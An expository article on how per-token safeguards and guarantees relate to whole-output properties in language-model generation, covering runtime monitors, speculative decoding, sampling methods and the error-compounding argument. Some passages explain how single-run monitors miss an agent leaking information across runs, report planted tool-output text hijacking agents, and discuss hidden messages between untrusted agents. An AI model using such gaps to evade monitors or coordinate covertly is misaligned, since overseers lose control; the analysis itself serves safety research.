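# Per-token guarantees and trajectory-level properties in autoregressive generation

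## What a check on one step can say about the whole

Autoregressive generation produces a sequence one element at a time, drawing each element from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Large language models write text this way. Agents, which are programs that let a language model choose actions such as sending an email or running a command, choose each action the same way. Most safeguards on these systems act on a single step, for example by ruling out a forbidden next word or blocking a tool call, but people usually care about the finished text or everything the agent did.

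A per-step guarantee is a statement that holds for each single word or action, given what came before it. A trajectory is a whole sequence from start to end, and a trajectory-level property is a statement about whole trajectories or their probabilities. The step from one to the other often fails in practice. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that monitoring agents while they run is the most mature way to enforce rules on them, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. (The horizon is the number of steps in a trajectory.)

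### Tokens, prefixes and the chain rule

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Most models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a toy example using the text "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". Replacing "dc" with "e" then gives "ede". On real text, the procedure produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

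The prefix is everything produced so far. Given a prefix, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the program running it picks one, appends it and repeats. The chain rule of probability links these single choices to the whole text:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If "the" opens a text with probability 0.05, "cat" follows it with probability 0.01, and "sleeps" follows "the cat" with probability 0.02, then the model starts a text with "the cat sleeps" once in 100,000 tries on average. Multiplying the probabilities is exact and doesn't require the tokens to be independent, because each probability takes the full prefix into account. Two systems with the same next-token probabilities on every prefix therefore produce whole texts with the same probabilities.

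An agent's sequence alternates between actions and observations, such as the contents of a web page the agent has opened. The chain rule still applies, with the agent determining the probability of each action given the history and the environment determining the probability of each observation given the history. A safeguard on the agent can change only the factors for actions.

### Rules, rates and distributions

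Some trajectory-level claims are rules that every trajectory must obey, such as "the agent never sends a message after reading a private file". A single violation refutes such a claim, and an inspector can check each trajectory separately.

Other claims bound the probability that a run breaks the rule, for example at one in a hundred. A single bad run doesn't refute such a claim, but the inspector can still grade each run separately and count the bad ones.

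Claims about the distribution itself are harder to check, because a single run cannot satisfy or violate them. Examples are that a fast sampler produces texts with exactly the probabilities of the model it imitates, or that an agent's messages do not depend on a secret. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the standard account of why. It defines a trace property as a set of traces (its word for trajectories), and a system has the property if all its traces lie in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, each representing a system that a policy allows. A bound on a probability is technically a hyperproperty too, since it concerns the system rather than any one run, but unlike a claim about secrecy, it is built from verdicts on single runs.

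Their simplest example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing to determine which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that they be independent of it. If some of its behaviours are removed so that it always outputs the secret bit, the new system leaks the secret, even though the old system could have produced each of its outputs. A safeguard that works by forbidding trajectories can therefore break a hyperproperty, which is a requirement on the whole set of trajectories, although it can never break a rule that every trajectory must obey on its own. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, classes robustness with information flow because both can be established only by comparing several runs.

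*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) extends this point to language-model agents. Its example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal whether a calendar slot is free, but may not let its proposals depend on why a slot is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 when the busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when it holds a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable alone, but the difference between them leaks the reason the slot is busy. Because a violation requires two runs that differ, every run complies when checked alone. A monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can therefore never raise an alarm for this policy. If the agent chooses at random, any one run could come from an agent that leaks or from one that does not, and a finite sample of runs gives only statistical evidence.

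Nine language models also judged such pairs of runs, in 30 trials each. When judging step by step, eight of the models never blocked anything. Kimi-K2.6 blocked a step in 3 trials, but this is weak evidence that it detected the leak, because it also blocked a step in one trial of the harmless control. When shown both runs together, eight models flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. A monitor that sees only single runs can still stop the leak by blocking every disclosure once the assistant has read the private details, but this also stops most of the useful work.

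### Safety, liveness and what a monitor can enforce

Rules that every trajectory must obey fall into further types, and what a step-by-step check can do depends on the type. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines these types, using "safety" as a technical term with no special link to harm.

- A property is a safety property if every trajectory that violates it has a finite prefix after which all continuations violate it too. Something bad has happened and nothing later can repair it.
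- A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies it. However badly things have gone, the good thing can still come.

"No message after reading a file" is a safety property. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, and so is termination, the requirement that a program eventually stop. Many ordinary requirements combine the two. For example, a program is totally correct if any result it returns is right (safety) and it does return one (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

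A monitor reads a trajectory as it unfolds and can raise an alarm or block the next step. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what a monitor can enforce if it can only halt the system. Such a monitor checks one execution, so the policy has to be a property of single executions. It has no access to future steps, so it cannot allow a forbidden prefix on the grounds that later steps might correct it. If it rejects an execution, it does so after finitely many steps. These conditions define a safety property, so a monitor of this type can enforce only safety properties.

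Schneider's monitor for the rule about files and messages is an automaton with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It blocks all messages in the second state. A check with no memory of earlier actions could enforce the rule only by banning all messages or all file reads.

The converse of this result is false, because a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation is final once the time is up, but halting the program cannot prevent the violation because time keeps passing. Enforcement also depends on what an algorithm can decide. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, proved that there is a monitor that stops all forbidden sequences of actions, and no permitted ones,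 if and only if some algorithm can decide which finite sequences are forbidden.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, reached a matching result for agents with tools, where a gate must allow or block each action before it takes irreversible effect. If the gate may never disturb a compliant run, it can enforce exactly the safety properties whose good prefixes are decidable. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot recall a payment it has let through. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce this property. Ray's theorem also assumes correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data. A deployed gate gets those answers from a classifier that makes mistakes, so its guarantee is at best probabilistic.

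### Finishing within a fixed length

Real outputs have a length limit, which makes "the text ends and is valid" a safety property. Without a limit, this requirement has a liveness part, because a text that has not ended may still end. With a limit of n tokens, every violation is certain by token n. Schneider likewise gets a safety property by replacing "nobody waits forever" with a maximum number of steps.

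This property is harder to monitor because a violation is usually certain well before the length limit. Suppose outputs have at most 10 tokens, each a single bracket, and every opening bracket needs a closing one. Six opening brackets in a row could begin a balanced string if there were no limit, but here they need six closing brackets and only four places remain. The monitor therefore has to forbid the sixth opening bracket, while a check only on whether the text so far is grammatical would allow it.

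In general, a prefix of length t is still good if some continuation of at most n − t tokens completes it correctly. A counter is enough to check this for brackets. For an arbitrary specification (a precise, machine-checkable statement of what the trajectory must satisfy), the monitor may have to search the possible continuations. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens with ten places left gives 10⁴⁰ full-length continuations. Amer and colleagues count bounded outputs among the cases where exact enforcement is possible, and a finite table would work in principle, but exact enforcement can still be far from practical.

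Halting is also of little use here, because a halted run has broken no rule in Schneider's sense but leaves the user with half a text. A useful safeguard has to steer generation. For text, this means masking, which sets the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero and rescales the rest, with a look-ahead that also forbids any token that would make a valid finish impossible. Even this may not be enough for an agent, because a finish that is still possible can depend on an observation that never comes.

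### Adding up small probabilities of failure

Where a check at each step is good but imperfect, probabilities have to carry the guarantee from the steps to the whole. Suppose that on every prefix the system can reach, the next step fails with probability at most e. Write Fₜ for the event that step t fails, and h for a prefix of t − 1 steps. Averaging over the prefixes that can occur gives

P(Fₜ) = Σₕ P(h) · P(Fₜ | h) ≤ e

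The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, since the sum counts a run with two failures twice. So

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ) ≤ n · e

If each of n steps fails with probability at most e, the probability that at least one fails is at most ne, by the union bound. For e = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this gives at most 10%. If the steps fail independently, each with probability exactly e, the probability is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

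The union bound does not need independence. With a 0.01% failure rate at each of 1,000 steps, the chance that a run contains a failure ranges from 0.01%, if the same runs fail at every step, to 10%, if no run fails more than once. If the limit e holds for every prefix, the chain rule gives a slightly tighter bound: the chance of getting through all n steps is at least (1 − e)ⁿ, so the chance of a failure is at most 9.5%, with or without independence. A well-known argument that language models must fail on long outputs treats this upper bound as a prediction. The union bound is looser but requires only that the average failure rate at each step stay below e.

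Ray uses the bound to set a risk limit for each step. To keep the risk of an unsafe episode below δ over H steps, Ray limits the risk at each step to δ/H, which is 0.00005 for a 5% risk over 1,000 steps. When e = 0.0001, the bound n · e reaches 100% at 10,000 steps, so it is uninformative for trajectories of that length or longer. The bound also covers only violations in which some step fails. It does not limit the risk of a trajectory breaking the rule while every step passes, as in the calendar example.

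The limit e must hold on prefixes the system itself produces, which is the condition most easily overlooked. Training does not measure whether it does. The usual training objective is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Baptista and colleagues show that for whole texts it splits into one term per token, and that each term averages over prefixes from the training text. A low value therefore means that the model predicts well after text people wrote, but in use the model continues text it generated itself.

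A per-step failure rate measured only on familiar prefixes can greatly understate how often whole runs fail. Suppose 80% of runs stay on familiar prefixes, where the failure rate per step is 0.01%, while the other 20% move onto unfamiliar prefixes at the outset, where the rate is 1%. Over 1,000 steps, nearly all the runs on unfamiliar prefixes fail, and the overall failure rate is about 28%. Based on a test set drawn only from familiar prefixes, we would expect at most 10%.

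A safeguard can cause this shift, because a blocked agent goes on to try something else. Ray constructs two two-step systems that behave identically unless something blocks them. After a block at the first step, one ends harmlessly and the other proposes another violation, so nobody could tell the systems apart using only logs of unblocked runs, however many they had. Ray then ran an agent on 389 tasks, with and without a gate, after planting text in the tools' output to hijack the agent. With one gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and 5 only when it was present. With a lighter gate, the counts were 29 and 22. Some of the attacks that succeeded only under a gate may be due to chance, if the agent's choices vary between runs, but the lighter gate's results give reason to doubt that failure rates measured without it still hold when it is used.

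## Speculative decoding: exactness at each token that carries over to the whole text

A per-token guarantee carries over to the whole text without loss if it fixes the exact probability of every token after every prefix. Speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by language models, has such a guarantee. A small model drafts a few tokens, a large model (the target) scores them all at once, and a random test decides which to keep. In exact arithmetic, every finished text has the same probability as if the target alone had generated it. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the method, and a DeepMind team developed it independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023).

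A large model can score a draft faster than it can write the same text. On each pass, the chips have to read billions of parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Scoring five tokens in one pass therefore takes about as long as producing one.

### The acceptance rule and its proof

Write q(x) for the probability that the draft model gives to token x after some prefix, and p(x) for the target's probability. One round goes as follows:

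1. The draft model writes a few tokens, one at a time.
2. The target processes the prefix and the whole draft in a single pass. This gives its probabilities at each drafted position and at the position after the last one.
3. The program goes through the draft from left to right and keeps each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, the program discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), so only tokens that the draft model underrates can come up.
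5. If the program keeps the whole draft, it draws one more token from the target's probabilities.

Each round produces at least one token, and at most one more than the draft contains. Suppose the vocabulary has just three words:

| Word | Target p | Draft q | Drafted and kept | Drawn as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| green | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
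| blue | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The draft model proposes "red" too often, so the program keeps it only five times in seven. The rejections have a total probability of 0.2, which the replacement rule splits between "green" and "blue" so that the totals match the target.

The general proof takes three lines. The probability of drafting x and keeping it is

q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

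Let β be the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all tokens, which is the chance that the program keeps the drafted token. It rejects with probability 1 − β. The amounts max(0, p(x) − q(x)) are equal to p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), so they also sum to 1 − β, and this is the number that rescales them. Adding the two ways of producing x gives

min(p(x), q(x)) + (1 − β) · [p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))] / (1 − β) = p(x)

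The result holds after every prefix, whatever mix of kept drafts and replacements it contains. The next token always has the target's probabilities given the text so far. Discarded drafts are not part of that text, so they do not affect later tokens. By the chain rule, whole texts therefore have the target's probabilities too.

Speculative decoding preserves every trajectory-level probability of the target model. If the target breaks some rule in 1% of its texts, so does the faster system. Prefixes occur as often as they would under the target alone, so generation does not drift onto unfamiliar ones. The guarantee holds even for a draft model that guesses at random, as long as the q in the acceptance test is the distribution the drafted tokens were sampled from.

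A poor draft model reduces the speedup but doesn't change the distribution of the output. If the program keeps each drafted token with probability α, independently of the others, a draft of γ tokens yields (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α) tokens per pass on average. For α = 0.8 and γ = 5, this is about 3.7. Leviathan and colleagues made the 11-billion-parameter model T5-XXL translate 2.6 times as fast by drafting with a 77-million-parameter model. Chen and colleagues sped up the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5. Chinchilla solved 47.0% of a set of programming problems with drafting and 45.1% without. Similar scores are weak evidence that the distributions are equal, so the claim of exactness depends on the proof.

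### What rounding does to the guarantee

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so Chen and colleagues claim exactness only "within hardware numerics". Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. The Thinking Machines essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A pass over five tokens can add numbers in a different order from a pass over one, which slightly changes the target model's probabilities.

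The effect is easiest to see in greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. With exact arithmetic, decoding with and without drafts would give identical texts. *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) compared the two on 1,190 prompts, using a model that drafts for itself and generating texts of up to 128 tokens. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, only 45% of the texts matched. This rose to 87% in float16, which keeps more digits, and to 100% in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, 88% of English grammar corrections matched, but only 12% of English stories did. Scores on standard tasks did not fall systematically.

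The share of changed texts grows with length. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 150 prompts and scored four drafted tokens per pass. By token 64, 32% of the texts differed from those produced by decoding one token at a time, and by token 128, 60% did. Among other routine shortcuts, padding the prompts to a standard length changed 68% of the texts, and running four prompts together changed 69%.

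An experiment in *FACT* (2026) measures the error at one token separately from its effect on later tokens. Given the same prefix, decoding with and without drafts chose the same token at 12,672 of 12,800 positions, or 99%. When each continued from its own output, agreement fell to 79.9%, because the prefixes differ after the first mismatched token. If a 1% error rate applied independently at each token, about 28% of 128-token texts would contain no errors.

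These errors are milder than one would expect from the figures. All 128 disagreements in *FACT* occurred where the target model's top two scores were almost equal, and about 92% were exact ties. Khan and Kumar R likewise found only small gaps where texts first diverged. At such near-ties, a tiny change in a score can make greedy decoding pick a different token, whereas sampling would draw the two tokens about equally often with or without the change. A changed text is therefore poor evidence of a changed distribution. A different text can still matter to someone who needs one particular answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that early rounding differences can make a reasoning model follow a different line of argument and affect its accuracy.

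Near-ties also make real faults hard to detect. *SpecPilot* (2026) points out that a test requiring identical texts rejects sound systems, while comparing task scores lets faulty ones pass. For example, a system that scores drafts at too low a precision can change tokens that were not close to a tie. *SpecPilot* instead compares each token statistically with the output of a standard system.

One remedy is to make the order of the additions the same every time. Khan and Kumar R gave every pass the same width, filling unused places with dummy tokens, and the model then produced the same text with and without drafts on all 100 prompts. Drafting still saved passes, using 0.75 per token. But both sets of texts differed from ordinary one-token-at-a-time decoding on 66 prompts, so the method makes two ways of running the model agree but does not ensure that either is close to exact arithmetic. On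 a shared server, the width of a pass also depends on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines therefore recommends routines whose order of addition does not depend on the number of requests.

### Adding up small errors in the probabilities

Other departures from exactness are deliberate. Khan and Kumar R mention methods that gain speed by accepting the target's second choice when it is close enough to the first. The KL divergence is a convenient way to keep account of such errors because, as in the training objective, it splits into one term per token. For a target P and an imitation Q writing n tokens,

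D(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[ D( P(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ) ]

where t runs from 1 to n and E averages over the prefixes that P writes. If the divergence is at most 0.001 nats after every prefix (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms), it is at most 1 nat for a text of 1,000 tokens.

The total variation between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality limits it to √(D/2), which is about 0.71 when D is 1 nat. If the target breaks a rule in 1% of its texts, this limit alone would not rule out an imitation that breaks it in 70%.

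The true total variation can come fairly close to the limit. Suppose each token is one of two words. The target produces each word half the time, while the imitation produces the first word 52.2% of the time, a divergence of 0.001 nats per token. Someone who sees a single token can guess which system wrote it with only 51% accuracy. In 1,000 tokens, the first word appears about 500 times under the target and 522 times under the imitation, with a standard deviation of about 16 in each case. The total variation is then about 0.52, and someone who sees the whole text can guess correctly 76% of the time.

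Adding up the per-token divergences before converting to total variation gives a better bound. Converting each token's divergence separately with Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation bound of about 0.022 per token. Over 1,000 tokens, these bounds add up to 22, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1.

Differential privacy, which limits how much an output can reveal about any one person's data, adds up per-token bounds in the same way. If changing one person's record changes each token's probability by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever the prefix, then it changes the probability of an n-token text by at most a factor of e^(nε), so each token uses ε of the total privacy budget.

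### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

Users often want to change the model's probabilities rather than match them, and they usually do this by setting the temperature. At temperature 1/α, the program raises every next-token probability to the power α and rescales the results to sum to one. A low temperature favours probable tokens, but it generally does not favour probable texts in the same way.

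It does not. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has six equally likely endings, so each text that begins with A has probability 0.1. B has one ending, and its single text has probability 0.4. Take α = 2:

- Squaring the token probabilities gives 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B. After rescaling, A has 69%.
- Squaring the text probabilities gives 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for A and 0.16 for B. After rescaling, B has 73%.

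The discrepancy comes from rescaling at every step. After A, the six endings have probability 1/6 each, and their squares sum to 1/6, so rescaling multiplies each square by six. After B, rescaling changes nothing. Relative to texts that begin with B, each text that begins with A is therefore six times as likely as it would be if the program rescaled once over all texts. Masking forbidden tokens also rescales at every step, so it can distort the probabilities of whole texts in the same way.

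*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives a general proof of this difference. Under the whole-text version, a token's weight is the sum of p(text)^α over all texts that continue from it. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of those texts first and then raises the total to the power α. It can therefore favour a token with many low-probability continuations over a token with one high-probability continuation. This may be a disadvantage in reasoning, where a plausible step can fail to lead to a solution.

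The whole-text weights depend on every possible continuation, so they cannot be read directly from the next-token probabilities. Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when only the ratios of its probabilities are known. The program writes a block of text, picks a random position, and rewrites everything from there on. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. After several attempts, it adds another block. With enough attempts, the samples approach the whole-text distribution.

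Karan and Du used α = 4 and measured single-attempt accuracy on mathematics problems (MATH500) and programming problems (HumanEval):

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Whole-text sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
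| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, which helps explain its poor results on programming. The two middle columns, low temperature and whole-text sampling, show the difference between adjusting probabilities token by token and adjusting them over whole texts. Whole-text sampling did better in all four rows, but low temperature accounts for most of the gain over plain sampling. On a test of general helpfulness, low temperature did slightly better than whole-text sampling with Phi-3.5-mini.

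The extra accuracy also takes more computation. Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding on MATH500. It is unclear how closely its samples match the intended distribution with ten attempts per block. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the standard sampler as slow to converge. They attribute this to choosing positions at random, when the whole-text distribution differs from the model's own mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain. Their version concentrates the rewriting at those points.

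### Truncation that removes the ending

Truncation is another common change to the token probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Both are meant to exclude unlikely tokens that would spoil the text, but they can also exclude the special end token, and the text stops only when the program draws that token.

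Suppose that after every prefix, the end token has a probability of 1% and ranks third. Without truncation, every text eventually ends, after 100 tokens on average. Truncation with k = 2 removes only 1% of the probability at each step, but then no text ever ends.

Welleck and colleagues studied this failure in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020). They call a decoding method incomplete if it considers only part of the vocabulary at each step, and they proved that such a method can produce endless texts even from a model whose own texts always end. They also observed endless texts in practice on a text-completion task. They proposed two remedies, a decoding method that never drops the end token and a model in which the probability of ending rises towards one as the text grows. Both prevented endless texts without making the writing worse. Systems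 in use normally also limit the length of a text, so the failure shows up as a text that breaks off.

### When nobody can compute the next-token probabilities

Speculative decoding has the advantage that the target model directly computes the next-token probabilities the method has to match. A distribution over whole texts that is defined another way also has next-token probabilities, by the chain rule, but it may be infeasible to compute them or even to sample from them.

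A text that consists of a large number followed by its prime factors is easy to produce by choosing two large primes, multiplying them, and printing the product followed by the primes. A program that writes from left to right and remembers only the text so far has to print the product first and then find the factors from it. Anyone with an efficient program of this kind could factor a large number by supplying it as the prefix and reading the continuation. So no such program exists unless factoring is easy, and much of cryptography relies on factoring being hard.

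*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) credits this example to Wu and develops a general theory. The paper's sequential sampler has one circuit per token. Each circuit receives the full prefix, fresh random bits and up to k bits of private state from the previous step. Each circuit must also be efficient, meaning its size grows only polynomially with the length of the text. The sampler is stateless when k = 0. A language model without hidden text is stateless in this sense because it could recompute any stored intermediate results from the prefix.

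An efficient stateless sampler can come close to a distribution, in KL divergence, if and only if the distribution's next-block pseudoentropy is close to its true entropy. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. Next-block pseudoentropy measures how unpredictable each next token appears to an observer who knows the prefix but has limited computing power, added up over the text. Arnon and colleagues give this result as a precise form of one by Vadhan and Zheng.

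A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random, is an extreme case. If it turns 128 random bits into 1,000, the output's true entropy is at most 128 bits, but its apparent entropy is about 1,000 bits because each next bit looks random to any efficient observer. An efficient stateless sampler can do little better than toss a fair coin for each bit. More training would not help, because the theorem covers every efficient circuit.

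The task is easy with private state because the sampler can store the seed. Arnon and colleagues proved that a stateless sampler can imitate one with k bits of state, but their construction takes about 2^k times as much computation. At each step it reruns the earlier steps many times and keeps the runs that match the actual text. It uses these runs to estimate the probability of each hidden state, draws a state from that distribution, and uses it to produce the next token. There are about 1,000 possible states for 10 bits and more than 10³⁸ for 128 bits. Arnon and colleagues also proved that any method that estimates the state from independent samples needs a number of samples proportional to 2^k. This does not rule out a faster method of another kind.

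The order of writing also matters. A program that can insert tokens anywhere can write the prime factors first and then put their product in front of them, without any private state. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), some pseudorandom generators have output that such a program can produce but that no program filling in positions in a fixed order can. Under a stronger assumption of the same kind, insertion still cannot produce some distributions that are easy to produce by other means.

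Hidden reasoning removes the obstacle for models that write from left to right. Such a model can choose the primes and multiply them in text the reader does not see, then print the product followed by the primes. The full sequence is primes, product, primes, and each token is easy to produce from the tokens before it. In the theorem's terms, the hidden text is a private state of perhaps thousands of bits. A tool has the same effect, because an outside program can choose the primes and store them until the model needs them.

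Arnon and colleagues also think the limitation could be useful for safety. They proved that samplers with little private state cannot perform public-key steganography, in which agents without a shared secret hide messages in ordinary-looking text. This would restrict secret coordination between untrusted agents, but only if they have no private scratchpad and no tool that encrypts for them.

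## The argument that small token errors doom long outputs

The best-known argument about per-token errors concludes that language models cannot write long correct answers. Yann LeCun's lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) gives it on a single slide. If each token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

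At an error rate of 1% per token, the probability of an error-free output is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses this decay as a half-life of about 0.69/e tokens, where e is the error rate. The half-life is roughly 70 tokens at 1% and 700 at 0.1%, so a lower error rate delays the decay but doesn't prevent it. LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He proposed that a system search for a good answer in an abstract representation and only then turn it into text.

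### What the argument needs

The slide draws the correct answers as a small tree inside the tree of all possible token sequences. A text leaves the small tree at the first token after which no continuation could make it correct, so leaving is final in the same way as violating a safety property. Write eₜ for the probability that token t takes the text outside, given that it was still inside. The chain rule then gives

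P(correct) = (1 − e₁) · (1 − e₂) · … · (1 − eₙ)

This holds exactly, whether or not errors are independent. If every eₜ is at least e, the probability of a correct text is at most (1 − e)ⁿ. The argument is valid in this form, but its conclusion depends on whether the chance of a fatal error stays above some fixed level as the text grows.

The error rate per token need not be constant. If it is 1% for the first 100 tokens and halves with every further 100, the chance of a correct text never falls below 13%. The rate could also rise. Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, gave grade-school mathematics problems to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found that longer answers shared less information per token with the reference solution. They then assume that the chance of a correct reasoning step shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each step, which makes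 long solutions fail even faster than in LeCun's formula. But they chose this form for convenience and did not derive it. It implies a very abrupt collapse, with the chance of a correct step falling from 37% to 14% and then to 5% over three consecutive steps.

The independence assumption matters when people estimate e by averaging over many prompts. Suppose a model never errs on half of all prompts and has a 2% chance of erring at each token on the other half. The average error rate at the first token is 1%, which would make 37% of 100-token answers correct if errors were independent. The actual share is 57%, and at 1,000 tokens it is still 50% because the model never errs on half the prompts.

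LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide from September 2025 that states the assumption. Fridman asked whether training on mostly true text might pull answers back towards the truth. LeCun replied that fine-tuning could cover perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but never the enormous range of other possible prompts. He may well be right, but the failures he describes depend more on the prompt than on the length of the answer, so they fit the example with two kinds of prompt better than a single per-token error rate e.

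A model can sometimes recover from a mistake. If readers care only about the final result, a model that miscalculates a sum and then corrects it has not left the tree of correct answers. Miranda suggests instead treating the text as being in one of two states, on track or off track. If each token has a 1% chance of taking an on-track text off track and a 10% chance of bringing an off-track text back, then a text of any length beyond a few dozen tokens ends on track with probability 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%.

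Miranda proposes fitting both curves to the success rates of models paired with a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, but reports no results. If the curve that allows for recovery fits better, the important comparison is between language models with and without a checker. Voting among several attempts, covered in the section on the Tower of Hanoi, is another form of repair. Neither method helps with irreversible actions, such as payments.

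Estimates of e can also be too high because they treat one reference text as the only correct answer. LeCun's slide allows for a set of correct answers, but measuring e by counting differences from a reference text treats every synonym as an error. Even a perfect model is very unlikely to produce any particular long text. If it chooses evenly between two equally good tokens at each step, a specific 100-token text has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, although every text the model writes is good. In the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a commenter similarly objects that text unlike the training data can still be coherent and true.

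### One slip that spoils the rest

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions, met the same problem earlier. Text generation is a special case in which the writers of the training text are the expert, the prefix is the situation and the next token is the action. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on the loss from the learner's errors that grows with the square of the horizon T.

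Suppose the learner departs from the expert at a fraction e of steps, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. By the union bound, the chance that a run of T steps contains a departure is at most eT. After a departure, the learner may face situations that the training data never covered. At worst it pays a cost of 1 at every step, or T in total. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

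eT · T = eT²

For e = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 10. If each error affected only the step where it happened, the figure would be eT, or 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight. In the worst case, all the errors come at the first step. A learner that errs 10% of the time on the first step, and never on later steps of the expert's path, has an average error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps. If the first error adds a cost of 1 for that step and every step after it, the expected cost is 10. With the same average rate spread evenly over the steps, it is 4.9.

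Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen, whose formula describes a program that repeats a bit by copying its own last output. If each copy has a 0.001 probability of error, a 100-step run contains 4.7 wrong bits on average, because the program keeps copying a wrong bit until another error flips it back. In a test that supplied the correct previous bit at every step, the program would average only 0.1 errors per run.

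LeCun's formula and the quadratic bound measure different things. With e = 0.001, about 90% of 100-step runs contain no slip. The bound grows quadratically because longer runs have both more chances to slip and more steps that can go wrong after a slip.

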